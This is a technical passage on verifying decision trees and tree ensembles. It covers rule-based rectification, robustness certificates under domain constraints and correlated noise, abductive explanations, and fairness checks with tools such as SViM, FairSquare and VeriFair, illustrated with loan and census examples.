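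Simplifying a model after adding a rule can leave it smaller than the original. In PyXAI's *Rectification for Decision Trees*, adding a rule with several conditions to a COMPAS tree increases its size from 1,079 nodes to 3,559. Deleting tests whose outcome is certain brings it back to 1,079, and merging identical branches leaves 619. A broad rule gives many leaves the same answer, so whole subtrees collapse into single leaves. In PyXAI's *Rectification for Random Forests*, a forest of 100 trees grows from 89,814 nodes to 290,854, then shrinks to 60,176 after simplification.

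The COMPAS example also shows that correcting one prediction can change the predictions for other people. The tree wrongly predicted that one person would not reoffend, and PyXAI explains that it did so because the person had no prior offences, had a score factor of 0 and was not under 25. The example then assumes the user knows that everyone with these characteristics will reoffend, and rectifies the tree accordingly. It is only meant to demonstrate the function, but four of the ten records it prints match the rule, and three of those four people did not reoffend. The explanation identifies inputs that the model treats alike, but doesn't show that the prediction should be reversed for all of them.

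According to PyXAI's *Rectification for Boosted Trees*, the library can rectify only single trees and random forests with two classes, and methods for boosted trees and more classes are still in development. PyXAI's *Release Notes* list no extension of rectification in version 2.0.0. The rectification function also expects conditions written as the model's own tests. The pruned loan tree tests only income, so it seems a user could not directly give it a rule about savings.

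After rectifying a forest, PyXAI can check that the new model follows the rule, but according to its *Class ExplainerRF (extends Explainer)*, this check is off by default because it can be slow. There is some reason to turn it on, since Huang, Izza and colleagues audited the library's explanations in 2025 and reported many errors. In PyXAI's *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*, the developers acknowledge one bug, in the handling of tied votes in random forests, and say they have fixed it. They attribute most of the other discrepancies to the auditors' different definition of an explanation. The bug matters for rectification because users can turn an explanation directly into a rule, and a faulty explanation may then change predictions that the user didn't intend to change.

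## Certificates when some attribute combinations cannot occur

A path that already requires an income above $50,000 doesn't need a test for an income above $30,000. Removing that test relies on a fact about incomes rather than about the model. Many other facts limit which inputs can exist, but a distance ball doesn't account for them, because each attribute can change by up to ε independently of the others.

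Real attributes often depend on one another. Some dependencies hold by definition, as when a model uses debt, income and the ratio between them. Others come from one-hot coding, which turns a category into several yes-or-no attributes. For example, employment status might become "employee", "self-employed" and "unemployed". Exactly one is true of each applicant, so only three of the eight combinations can occur. Dependencies can also be physical. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) gives the example of rain and a wet road.

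### Impossible applicants inside the ball

Suppose a compulsory savings scheme ensures that everyone with an income above 5 has savings above 4. In the loan tree, applicant B (income 4.9, savings 1) has an exact radius of 2, because an income just above 5 and savings just above 3 would get B the loan. Under the scheme that combination cannot occur, so B would need savings above 4. The exact radius among possible applicants is therefore 3.

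The certificate for radius 2 still holds, because a proof about every input in the square also covers the inputs that can occur. Counterexamples are less reliable. At radius 2.5, the verifier may return an applicant with income 5.1 and savings 3.1, a combination that cannot occur, and B then counts as not robust. As long as the ball contains every real change, this error can only make verified accuracy too low.

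### Real changes outside the ball

A derived attribute can cause the opposite error. Suppose a tree grants a loan if the ratio of debt to income is at most 0.62. An applicant with income 4 and debt 2 has a ratio of 0.5 and gets the loan. The bank checks whether the decision holds when income and debt change by up to 1 and the ratio by up to 0.1. The ratio never exceeds 0.6 in the box defined by these limits, so a sound verifier certifies the approval. But if income falls by 1, the ratio rises to 2/3, or about 0.67, and the tree rejects the applicant. The proof is correct for the box but doesn't cover this change, because the new ratio is above 0.6.

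The bank could widen the band. If income and debt can both change by 1, the ratio can lie anywhere from 1/5 = 0.2 to 3/3 = 1, so the band has to extend 0.5 upwards. The wider box contains all the real changes, along with impossible applicants such as one with income 5, debt 1 and a ratio of 1. It is more precise to stop treating the ratio as a separate attribute. For positive incomes,

debt / income ≤ 0.62 exactly when debt ≤ 0.62 · income

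and a MILP or SMT solver can handle the second form. If income and debt can each change by r, the approval is safe while 2 + r ≤ 0.62 · (4 − r), so the exact radius is about 0.30. The graph method of Chen and colleagues can't use this condition directly, because it requires boxes and the condition cuts them diagonally.

One-hot coding, which turns a category such as employment status into one yes-or-no attribute per value, can make a certificate almost meaningless. Changing one of these attributes can only give an applicant two employment statuses or none, and neither can occur. A real move from self-employed to employee changes two attributes, so a certificate against one change doesn't cover it. The joint certificates of Horváth and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the whole category as one attribute.

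Sensitivity checks have the same weakness. A check that changes only income keeps the ratio at 0.5, so it would find that the tree above does not depend on income.

### Domain theories

A domain theory is a logical formula that states which combinations of attribute conditions can occur. A verifier that uses a theory T searches for an input x′ that satisfies

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and T(x′) and f(x′) ≠ f(x)

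If there is none, no possible input within distance ε changes the answer.

Even an ordinary verifier uses a small theory, which includes rules such as "savings of at most 3 are also at most 6". Naik and colleagues impose the same order on thresholds when they count sensitive regions, so an attribute with three thresholds has only four possible combinations of test results instead of eight. According to PyXAI's *Theories*, other theories can come from experts or from the nature of the data. When a theory comes from the nature of the data, the user can specify the attribute types and the library encodes the theory automatically.

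To add the savings scheme to the loan tree's MILP, let p₀, p₁ and p₂ again stand for "income ≤ 5", "savings ≤ 6" and "savings ≤ 3", and let q stand for "savings ≤ 4". The new constraints are

p₂ ≤ q ≤ p₁

q ≤ p₀

The second line is the scheme: savings of at most 4 require an income of at most 5. For B, the distance b must satisfy

0.1(1 − p₀) ≤ b

2(1 − p₂) + (1 − q) + 2(1 − p₁) ≤ b

Without the scheme, the best solution has p₀ = 0, p₂ = 0 and q = 1, so b = 2. The scheme forces q to be 0 when p₀ is 0, which raises b to 3. A one-hot constraint, which requires the variables for the three employment statuses to sum to 1, is just as easy to add.

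A certificate that relies on the theory is guaranteed only if the theory is true. If some high earners are exempt from the scheme, someone with income 5.1 and savings 3.1 can apply, and the certificate of 3 for B is false. The certificate of 2 still holds because it doesn't depend on the scheme.

### Conditions that guarantee an answer

An abductive explanation is a set of conditions, all true of an input, that guarantees the model's answer. A set t explains the prediction for x if

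T(x′) and t(x′) ⇒ f(x′) = f(x) for every x′

An explanation is a certificate for a whole region, like the rules used to transfer a boosted ensemble's answers to a single tree. It is minimal if dropping any of its conditions would break the guarantee.

A theory can make explanations shorter because it leaves fewer inputs to check. In the loan tree, "income above 5 and savings above 3" guarantees a loan, but with the savings scheme, "income above 5" is enough.

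Audemard and colleagues give an example with a forest of three trees that vote on a loan of $100,000:

- The first tree grants the loan to applicants aged 26 to 60 who earn more than $30,000, and to those over 60 with a permanent position.
- The second grants it to applicants with a temporary position who earn more than $50,000.
- The third grants it to applicants over 25 if they have a permanent position, and otherwise to those who earn more than $50,000.

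An applicant aged 33 with a permanent position and an income of $52,000 gets votes from the first and third trees. The explanation is "over 25, at most 60, and earning more than $50,000". Anyone who meets these conditions passes the first tree's income test, and the third tree votes for them whatever their position.

Without a theory linking them, a verifier treats the two income tests as unrelated. It must then consider someone who earns more than $50,000 but not more than $30,000, and the forest could reject this person. The explanation therefore needs "more than $30,000" as a fourth condition.

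### How much mined rules shorten explanations

Audemard and colleagues measured a different reduction. They started with the theory that links thresholds and categories, and added mined rules like those they had used for rectification, except that these link attribute conditions to one another instead of predicting the class. The table shows how much shorter the explanations became on average:

| Data set | Forest, up to 100 rules | Forest, up to 100,000 rules | Single tree, up to 100,000 rules |
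|---|---|---|---|
| CNAE | 16.8% | 96.7% | 71.1% |
| Divorce | 9.5% | 82.6% | 19.5% |
| Biodegradation | 0.1% | 37.4% | 38.7% |
| Australian credit | 0.1% | 3.7% | 21.2% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0% | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| German credit | 0.1% | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Balance | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The largest reductions need thousands of rules, and each rule is a claim about what can occur. In the loan example, Audemard and colleagues suppose that mining produces the rule "everyone aged 26 to 60 earns more than $50,000", which shortens the explanation to "aged 26 to 60". But a 30-year-old with a permanent position could earn $28,000, and the forest rejects this applicant, so the shorter explanation is wrong.

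The experiment could not reveal such failures because the researchers discarded every test case that broke a mined rule before measuring the explanations. It is also unlikely that anyone would review 100,000 rules by hand.

### Why a theory makes explanations harder to find

Finding a minimal explanation for a single tree takes polynomial time without a theory, but is NP-hard in general with one. Audemard and colleagues take the hardness result from *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* (2024).

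A proposed explanation is valid if no possible input both meets its conditions and reaches a leaf with the opposite prediction. Checking this only requires comparing the explanation's conditions with those on the path to each such leaf, unless a theory rules out some attribute combinations. The check then requires deciding whether a formula is satisfiable, and a theory can encode any 3-SAT instance.

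Simple theories don't cause this difficulty. The order of thresholds and the rule that nobody has two employment statuses only exclude pairs of conditions, and fast algorithms exist for formulas made entirely of such constraints. The mined rules could link three conditions, which is enough to make the problem hard in the worst case.

For forests, finding a minimal explanation is hard even without a theory. Audemard and colleagues therefore look for conditions that guarantee the right vote from each tree in some majority of the forest. They also replace full logical reasoning with unit propagation, which applies a rule only when all but one of its conditions are settled. For example, it doesn't deduce b from "a or b" and "not a or b". The explanations are correct if the theory is, but may contain superfluous conditions. Finding one took less than a second on average, even with 100,000 rules.

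### Explanations that are true but superfluous

Constraints can also make some explanations redundant. In an example from Cooper and Amgoud, a classifier gives a positive answer for anyone who is a woman or pregnant. For a pregnant woman, both "woman" and "pregnant" guarantee the answer. Under the constraint that only women can be pregnant, the explanation "woman" already covers everyone that "pregnant" covers.

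An explanation can include attributes that the model ignores. Suppose a classifier uses only one attribute, which is true exactly when at least 10 of 20 other attributes are true. If all 21 are true, any 10 of the other 20 guarantee the classifier's output, so there are 184,756 superfluous explanations.

Cooper and Amgoud address this by comparing coverage, the set of possible inputs to which an explanation applies. They discard an explanation if another one covers all the same inputs and more. With the savings scheme, the two minimal explanations for B's rejection are "savings at most 3" and "income at most 5 and savings at most 6". Under the scheme, everyone with savings of at most 3 also has an income of at most 5, so the second explanation covers everyone the first does, and more. Cooper and Amgoud would keep the second, although it is longer.

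Finding such explanations is considerably harder than finding ordinary ones. Cooper and Amgoud also propose checking only a sample of possible inputs, such as a data set. This takes much less computation, but the explanations are then not guaranteed to hold for people outside the sample, and taken together they may no longer be coherent.

### Searching for sensitive pairs

A sensitivity check can search the whole input space, so the pair of inputs it returns is often implausible. Varshney and colleagues tested whether a model trained on census data was sensitive to sex. An ordinary search found a pair of 86-year-olds who worked 99 hours a week without pay and had both a capital gain of 10,585 and a capital loss of 3,142.

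Their tool SViM makes two copies of the MILP variables, one for each person, and sets the variables for all unchanged attributes equal. To speed up this NP-hard search, the researchers added constraints that don't change which pairs are valid. If no test on the path to a leaf uses a changing attribute, both people reach that leaf or neither does:

l⁽¹⁾ = l⁽²⁾

Only the other leaves can cause a difference. If one total score must be at least δ and the other at most −δ, then

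Σ (l⁽¹⁾ − l⁽²⁾) · score ≥ 2δ

where the sum runs over those other leaves. In the version of the loan tree that tests savings first, two of the four leaves don't depend on income, so this sum has only two leaves. SViM also asks the solver to make the difference between the scores as large as possible, which guides it towards a valid pair.

With a one-hour limit per query, SViM finished all 1,290 queries on two-class models. The earlier tool by Ahmad and colleagues ran out of time on 205, and the original MILP encoding ran out of time on 153. On models with more than two classes, SViM finished all 538 queries, while the original encoding failed on 256. Letting more attributes change made the search faster, because fewer fixed attributes remained to search over.

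The limit of 800 trees of depth 8 mentioned earlier comes from the paper's abstract, which combines the largest tree count and the largest depth from different models. The models with 800 trees had a maximum depth of 5 or 6, and the two-class models of depth 8 had 60 trees. The largest two-class ensemble therefore had at most about 51,000 leaves, rather than the roughly 200,000 that 800 trees of depth 8 could have.

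### Keeping the pairs near the data

SViM has two ways of looking for more realistic pairs. The first scores each pair by how common its attribute values are. If π_f(v) is the share of training cases whose attribute f lies between the same two neighbouring thresholds as v, the score is

u(x, x′) = Π π_f(x_f) · π_f(x′_f)

with the product taken over all attributes. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which the MILP solver maximises instead of the difference between the model's scores.

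The second method uses an SMT solver to find boxes that contain no training cases. Each box limits only a few attributes. SViM finds up to 1,500 boxes and forbids solutions inside them.

Varshney and colleagues measured the distance from the nearest data point to the region around each pair, ignoring the attributes that were allowed to change. The last two columns compare each method with the ordinary search:

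| Search | Average distance | Closer to the data | Farther from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.57 | – | – |
| Empty boxes | 0.31 | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| Common values | 0.26 | 76.6% | 22.1% |
| Both | 0.17 | 86.7% | 12.1% |

The pairs are clearly more realistic on average, but the score only ranks them. If every sensitive pair is far from the data, the solver still returns the highest-scoring one. Varshney and colleagues mention that one could require a minimum score, but even that would not exclude people with impossible attribute combinations, because the score treats attributes as independent.

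Suppose 40% of the people in a data set are husbands, 5% are wives and 33% are women. Combining "husband" with "woman" scores 0.40 · 0.33 = 0.13, while combining "wife" with "woman" scores 0.05 · 0.33 = 0.017. The contradictory combination therefore scores about eight times as high as the sensible one.

When SViM's data-aware search tested the census model for sensitivity to age, it returned two people, each recorded as both "Husband" and "Female". Both had doctorates, but their education number, a code for the same qualification, was 13.5, and 13 stands for a bachelor's degree. The reported distance from the data was only 0.019, but this is the distance to a whole region with the same answer. A realistic pair may therefore exist nearby, even though the pair SViM printed is unrealistic.

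In the test for sex, the data-aware search changed a husband from male to female but left the relationship as "Husband". A domain theory could forbid this combination, but the check would then skip every husband. To include married people, the bank would have to let the relationship change along with sex, so that "Husband" becomes "Wife".

The empty boxes are strict constraints, so they guarantee that neither member of a pair falls inside one. But people who weren't in the training data may fall inside an empty box. Suppose no past applicant with an income above 5 had savings between 3 and 6. Every pair that shows the loan tree's sensitivity to income has one member in that box. If SViM excluded the box, it would find no pair, and the tree would seem not to depend on income. Yet two new applicants with savings of 5 could still get different answers because of their incomes.

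A bank should therefore run the ordinary search first. If that search finds no pair, changing the chosen attributes alone cannot change the answer for anyone. If it finds a pair, the data-aware search can look for a more realistic one, which someone still has to check against what is known about real applicants.

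## Probability certificates when attributes are correlated

A bank can check how likely a troublesome input is, instead of whether one can occur at all. A probability certificate bounds the chance that an error in an applicant's record changes the decision, or the gap between a model's approval rates for two groups. Computing it requires a probability distribution over inputs as well as the model. The calculation is easiest when it assumes that the attributes are independent, but if they are correlated, the certificate can be false even if the calculation contains no mistakes.

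### Adding up the boxes

*Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions*, by Schweimer and Scher, deals with accidental errors such as sensor noise or faulty data processing. It defines the robustness of a prediction as the probability that the prediction survives the error:

R(x) = P(f(x + noise) = f(x))

For a tree or an ensemble, the calculation has four steps:

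1. Collect the thresholds on each attribute from all the trees.
2. Cut the input space at every threshold. If attribute i has m_i different thresholds, this gives (m₁ + 1) · (m₂ + 1) · … · (m_d + 1) boxes.
3. Run the model on one point in each box to find the box's label.
4. Integrate the noise distribution over each box that has the same label as x, and add up the results.

If the noise on each attribute is independent of the rest, the probability of a box is a product:

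P(box) = Π_i [F_i(u_i) − F_i(l_i)]

Here l_i and u_i are the ends of the box for attribute i, and F_i(v) is the probability that the noisy value of that attribute is at most v.

The loan tree's thresholds divide the input space into 2 · 3 = 6 boxes, and the tree grants loans in three of them. For an applicant with income 6 and savings 4, and independent standard normal noise on each attribute, the noisy input falls in these three boxes with probabilities 0.6887, 0.0191 and 0.0036. The applicant is therefore still approved with probability 0.711, the sum of the three.

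Unlike the noise in randomized smoothing, which the certifier chooses, this distribution is a claim about real errors, and it can be wrong.

### How dependence changes the answer

Pruning by a robust gain of 0.2 left a simpler tree, which grants a loan only if income is above 5 and savings are above 3. For the same applicant, each test gives the right result unless the noise is −1 or lower, so each is right with probability 0.841. If the errors are independent, both tests are right with probability 0.841² ≈ 0.71, and the bank might certify that the approval holds with probability at least 70%.

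The table shows the true probability when the errors are jointly normal but correlated:

| Correlation between the errors | Probability that the approval survives |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.683 |
| −0.5 | 0.686 |
| −0.15 | just under 0.700 |
| 0 | 0.708 |
| 0.5 | 0.745 |
| +1 | 0.841 |

A correlation of −0.15 between the errors in the two figures is enough to make the 70% claim false. Negative correlation can arise if clerks sometimes record a savings deposit as income, which makes the income figure too high and the savings figure too low. A wrong exchange rate produces positive correlation because it pushes both figures in the same direction. The attributes themselves can be correlated even when the errors are not. For example, high earners may save more while the mistakes in their records remain unrelated.

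Negative correlation lowers the probability that the approval survives here because failing either test loses the loan, and the two tests fail together less often. At correlation +1 they always fail together, and at −1 they never do. The effect is reversed for a tree that grants a loan if either test succeeds. The approval then survives with probability 0.841 at correlation +1, 0.975 under independence and 1 at −1. Therefore, no single assumption about the sign of the correlation is cautious for every tree.

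### Errors that do not follow the bell curve

Schweimer and Scher handle correlated normal noise by integrating the joint normal density over each box. For other kinds of noise, they reverse a technique called NORTA ("normal to anything"), which generates correlated random values by transforming normal ones. They move the thresholds instead of the values:

1. Replace each threshold v with F_i(v), a number between 0 and 1.
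2. Replace that number with Φ⁻¹(F_i(v)), the point at which a standard normal variable reaches the same probability.
3. Convert each rank correlation ρ, which compares the order of values instead of their size, into an ordinary correlation r = 2 sin(πρ/6).
4. Integrate a joint normal density with these correlations over the transformed boxes.

Suppose the applicant's true savings fall below the recorded 4 by an exponentially distributed amount with a mean of 0.5. The true savings are then at most 3 with probability 0.135, so the savings threshold moves to −1.10. The income threshold moves to −1. A rank correlation of −0.3 corresponds to r = −0.313, and the applicant is still approved with probability 0.714. If savings and income were independent, the probability would be 0.727.

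The method is exact only if the joint distribution has this form, which the correlations alone cannot establish. Suppose the errors in income and savings are equal unless one of them is below −1, the lowest 15.9% of its distribution. The other is then drawn at random from the next 15.9%, between −1 and −0.475. Each error on its own is still standard normal, and their correlation is 0.86. But the two tests never fail together, so the approval survives with probability 0.683, the same as at correlation −1. A joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.86 would give 0.79.

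Schweimer and Scher tested noise on six boosted trees that classify iris flowers, with a different distribution for each of the four attributes and correlations between 0.1 and 0.3. Several predictions had a robustness of exactly 1 because some of the distributions have a lower limit, so the noise could not push a value below any threshold. The researchers chose the noise for illustration and did not compare the results with those for independent noise. For distributions that NORTA cannot represent, they tried general numerical integration, but the results were often unstable, especially for large boxes.

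### The price of cutting everywhere

The number of boxes grows quickly because every threshold cuts through the whole space. A tree with 20 tests on 20 different attributes has 21 leaves but 2²⁰ boxes, about a million. One could instead integrate over the leaf boxes of a single tree or, for a forest, over the overlaps between leaf boxes from different trees.

Schweimer and Scher trained a forest of five trees with depth 3 on images of handwritten digits, shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels. This forest has at most 8⁵ = 32,768 combinations of leaves, yet for one image the method integrated over 48,128 boxes. Ten images took between 2.5 and 15.5 minutes each. Larger forests soon exceeded the available storage.

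A shortcut skips the boxes that lie entirely outside a region containing 99% of the noise. This reduced the running time to between 1 and 99 seconds per image. The shortcut never raises the computed robustness and lowers it by at most one percentage point, so certificates based on it remain sound. On the iris data, it changed the results only in the fifth decimal place.

Sampling is a serious alternative. Schweimer and Scher compared their method with one that draws a million noisy copies of the input and counts the unchanged predictions, and the results agreed closely even with 100 attributes. The standard error of a million draws is at most 0.0005 whatever the number of attributes, and sampling works with any distribution from which one can draw. The box method avoids sampling error but still relies on assumptions about the noise.

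### Bounds that hold under any dependence

A bank that knows how often each test fails, but not how the failures go together, can still compute a guarantee. Let p_i be the probability that test i survives. The approval is lost if at least one test fails, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities:

P(at least one fails) ≤ Σ (1 − p_i)

The approval also cannot survive more often than its weakest test. For d tests, this gives the Fréchet bounds:

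max(0, Σ p_i − (d − 1)) ≤ P(all survive) ≤ min p_i

For the applicant with income 6 and savings 4, the lower bound is 0.841 + 0.841 − 1 = 0.683 and the upper bound is 0.841. A correlation of −1 gives the lower bound and +1 gives the upper, so without further information neither bound can be tightened, and the bank can certify 68% but not 70%.

The lower bound weakens as the number of attributes grows, because more failures can occur separately. The table assumes that each attribute has one test and that all the tests are equally reliable:

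| Attributes | Each survives 84.1%: lower bound | Each survives 84.1%: independent | Each survives 99%: lower bound | Each survives 99%: independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.683 | 0.708 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 3 | 0.524 | 0.596 | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| 5 | 0.207 | 0.422 | 0.950 | 0.951 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.178 | 0.900 | 0.904 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.700 | 0.740 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.000 | 0 | 0.366 |

The upper bound stays at 0.841 or 0.99 throughout. With seven or more tests at 84.1%, the lower bound is zero and guarantees nothing. When failures are rare, the bank loses little by using the lower bound, because even independent failures would seldom coincide.

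The same reasoning turns a certified radius into a probability certificate. If no change smaller than r can alter a prediction, then

P(prediction survives) ≥ 1 − Σ P(|error in attribute i| ≥ r)

Applicant B (income 4.9, savings 1) has a radius of 2 in the original loan tree, and a standard normal error reaches that size with probability 0.0455. The probability that at least one of the two attributes has such an error is at most 0.091, so B is still rejected with probability at least 0.909, no matter how the errors depend on each other. The same method works for ensembles and with a radius from any sound verifier.

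For a single tree, the boxes give a better bound. B can get a loan only if the noisy savings exceed 3, which has probability 0.023, so B stays rejected with probability at least 0.977. Assuming independence would give 0.990. Linear programming could find the tightest bound by treating the probability of each box as an unknown and requiring the totals for each attribute to match its distribution, but the number of unknowns would again be the number of boxes.

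### From errors in one record to a whole population

*Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (2024) uses the distribution of inputs instead of a distribution of errors. Weighted model integration computes the total probability of the inputs that satisfy a logical formula. The paper applies it to random forests and neural networks to check whether the probability that the prediction changes within distance ε of a test input is below 0.1. Combinations of attribute values that never occur get zero probability if the distribution is accurate.

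A distribution over inputs, called a population model, also makes it possible to verify group fairness. The usual requirement compares two approval rates:

P(approved | woman) / P(approved | man) > 0.85

Suppose the simplified loan tree is used in a population where men's incomes are normally distributed with a mean of 6 and women's with a mean of 5, both with a standard deviation of 2. Savings are independent of income and sex. Then 69% of men and 50% of women have an income above 5, so the ratio is 0.72 and the tree fails. It fails even though it never reads the applicant's sex, because income is correlated with sex.

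A population model with independent attributes removes the correlation between sex and income. Men and women then have the same income distribution, so every tree that does not use sex has a ratio of exactly 1 and passes, which means the test cannot detect indirect discrimination.

### FairSquare's 39 problems

*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) measured how much the population model matters. Its tool, FairSquare, describes a population with a small program that makes independent random draws but can use the result of one to choose the distribution of the next. In the paper's correlated models, the program draws a person's sex, then draws capital gains with a mean of $568 for women and $1,329 for men. The resulting attributes depend on each other, but the probability of a box of draws is still a simple product.

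FairSquare combines this program and the classifier into one formula. An SMT solver then looks for boxes of draws that all lead to the same outcome, such as a woman receiving a high salary. The boxes do not overlap, so their total probability is a lower bound on the probability of that outcome. Boxes for the opposite outcome give an upper bound. The search continues until the bounds show whether the ratio is above or below 0.85. It can take many solver calls, unlike the single pass used for independent attributes, but the bounds are sound at every stage.

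The researchers trained classifiers on census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and imagined an employer using them to set salaries. They combined 13 programs with three population models. The first treats attributes as independent. The second is a Bayesian network, which specifies which attributes influence which. The third is the same network with a rule that nobody's years of education exceed their age. The independent model has the same overall average capital gain as the network but, unlike the network, gives women and men the same average.

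FairSquare settled 32 of the 39 problems within its time limits. All 11 conclusive results under independence were "fair". Under the correlated models, 10 were fair and 11 unfair. The results for the decision trees were:

| Conditional statements in the tree | Accuracy | Independent | Network | Network with age rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 79% | fair | unfair | unfair |
| 14 | 71% | fair | fair | fair |
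| 16 | 79% | fair | unfair | unfair |
| 16, adjusted | 76% | fair | fair | fair |
| 44 | 82% | fair | unfair | unfair |

None of the four original trees reads sex, yet the three most accurate ones fail under both correlated models. The adjusted tree sometimes reverses a low-salary decision for a woman, with a probability of 15%. That was enough to make it pass, at a cost of three points of accuracy. (The paper's running text calls the largest tree undecided under the network without the age rule, but its table lists the tree as unfair, and a later tool reached the same verdict.)

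Such a result can arise from the correlation between sex and capital gains. In the network, a program that gave a high salary only to people with gains above $7,000 would select 10% of women and 25% of men, a ratio of 0.39. If sex and capital gains were independent, the two shares would be equal.

The correlated models are still crude. They draw capital gains from normal distributions so wide that about 45% of women and 44% of men have negative gains, although capital losses are a separate attribute. The verdict "unfair" is proved only for the people these models generate, and a better model of the census population could change it in either direction.

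### VeriFair's comparison

Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, replaced the search for boxes with sampling. Their tool, VeriFair, draws people from the population model, runs the classifier on them and estimates the two approval rates. It stops once the estimates are precise enough to decide whether the classifier satisfies the fairness property.

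An ordinary confidence interval assumes a sample size fixed in advance. Checking it after every draw and stopping once it supports a verdict would raise the probability of error above the stated level. VeriFair therefore uses adaptive bounds, which hold at all sample sizes at once. The researchers set the probability of a wrong verdict to at most 10⁻¹⁰. If the true ratio is exactly at the limit, the tool may never stop.

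Bastani and colleagues reran all 39 problems. VeriFair settled every one within 200 seconds and was faster than FairSquare on 30. Wherever both tools finished, they agreed. FairSquare ran out of time on four problems, including two tree problems that it had solved in the original experiments. The table gives running times for the trees:

| Conditional statements in the tree | Independent: FairSquare, VeriFair | Network with age rule: FairSquare, VeriFair |
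|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.1 s, 21.2 s | 5.8 s, 1.4 s |
| 14 | 4.1 s, 120.4 s | over 900 s, 190.1 s |
| 16 | 5.6 s, 17.3 s | 35.4 s, 3.1 s |
| 16, adjusted | 6.4 s, 3.1 s | 60.0 s, 24.0 s |
| 44 | 19.5 s, 33.3 s | over 900 s, 22.1 s |

FairSquare was usually faster on trees with independent attributes, while VeriFair was faster on all trees with the age rule. VeriFair spent much of its time running Python code. Compiling the slowest problem reduced its time from 190 seconds to 0.58 seconds.

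With every problem settled, all 13 programs pass when the attributes are assumed to be independent, but seven of them fail under each correlated model.

Whether a tree counts as fair also depends on the definition of fairness. Under the network with the age rule, the largest tree's ratio is too low, but VeriFair found the same tree fair under a causal definition, which allows sex to affect the outcome through education but not directly.

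VeriFair needs only samples from the population model, not its formula. Bastani and colleagues point out that it could therefore check a model using real people as they arrive. A bank could use its own applicants without describing how their attributes depend on one another, but an unfair model might make many decisions before VeriFair detected the unfairness.

### Shares of the input space

Some recent tools measure how much of the input space is affected, without using a population model. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) computes the share of inputs whose prediction stays the same when protected attributes change. Its tool, BoxQTE, uses an SMT solver to find pairs of boxes with different predictions, finds which inputs in one box can move to the other by changing protected attributes, and adds up the sizes of the affected regions.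 It gives upper and lower bounds that tighten as it runs.

BoxQTE found exact shares in all 25 tests on boosted ensembles of 50 trees with depth 3, taking 131 seconds on average. Changing age left the answer unchanged for 91.8% of a bank-marketing model's input space and 99.96% of a credit model's. The researchers drew almost a million examples of unequal treatment from the credit model's remaining 0.04%.

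These shares weight every input equally, which amounts to assuming that attributes in the population are uniform and independent. If age runs from 0 to 100, as in an example from Zhao and colleagues, a five-year-old borrower counts as much as a 45-year-old.

XCount, the tool by Naik and colleagues, instead counts the regions between thresholds, counting each once whatever its size. An extra threshold can therefore change the share without changing any prediction. Income matters in two of the original loan tree's six regions. If an ensemble that makes the same predictions also had savings thresholds at 4 and 5, income would matter in six of ten regions, though those regions would still cover 30% of the square. When Naik and colleagues compared models with different amounts of regularization, they avoided this problem by using all the models' thresholds in every count.

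XCount estimates the number of affected regions by splitting the problem into pairs of settings for the protected attributes, then sampling from the solutions to avoid counting a region twice. In the experiments, the estimate had at least a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true count. XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems within 30 minutes each, while the next best method solved 721. The experiments let a protected attribute cross only one threshold at a time, so they could miss unequal treatment that appears only after a larger change.

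Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. Suppose income and savings each range from 0 to 10, marital status affects a loan decision only when both are above 9, and the model has no other thresholds on those two attributes. The affected region is 1% of the income-savings space, but it is one of only four regions that the thresholds create. If applicants are spread evenly across the range of each attribute, the Fréchet bounds put the affected share of applicants between 0 and 10%. The share is 10% if savings always equal income, and zero if savings fall by the same amount as income rises.

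BoxQTE finds the affected regions, so a bank could count how many recent applicants fall inside them. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen applicants do, the 95% upper confidence limit on the affected share is 0.3%, however the attributes depend on each other.
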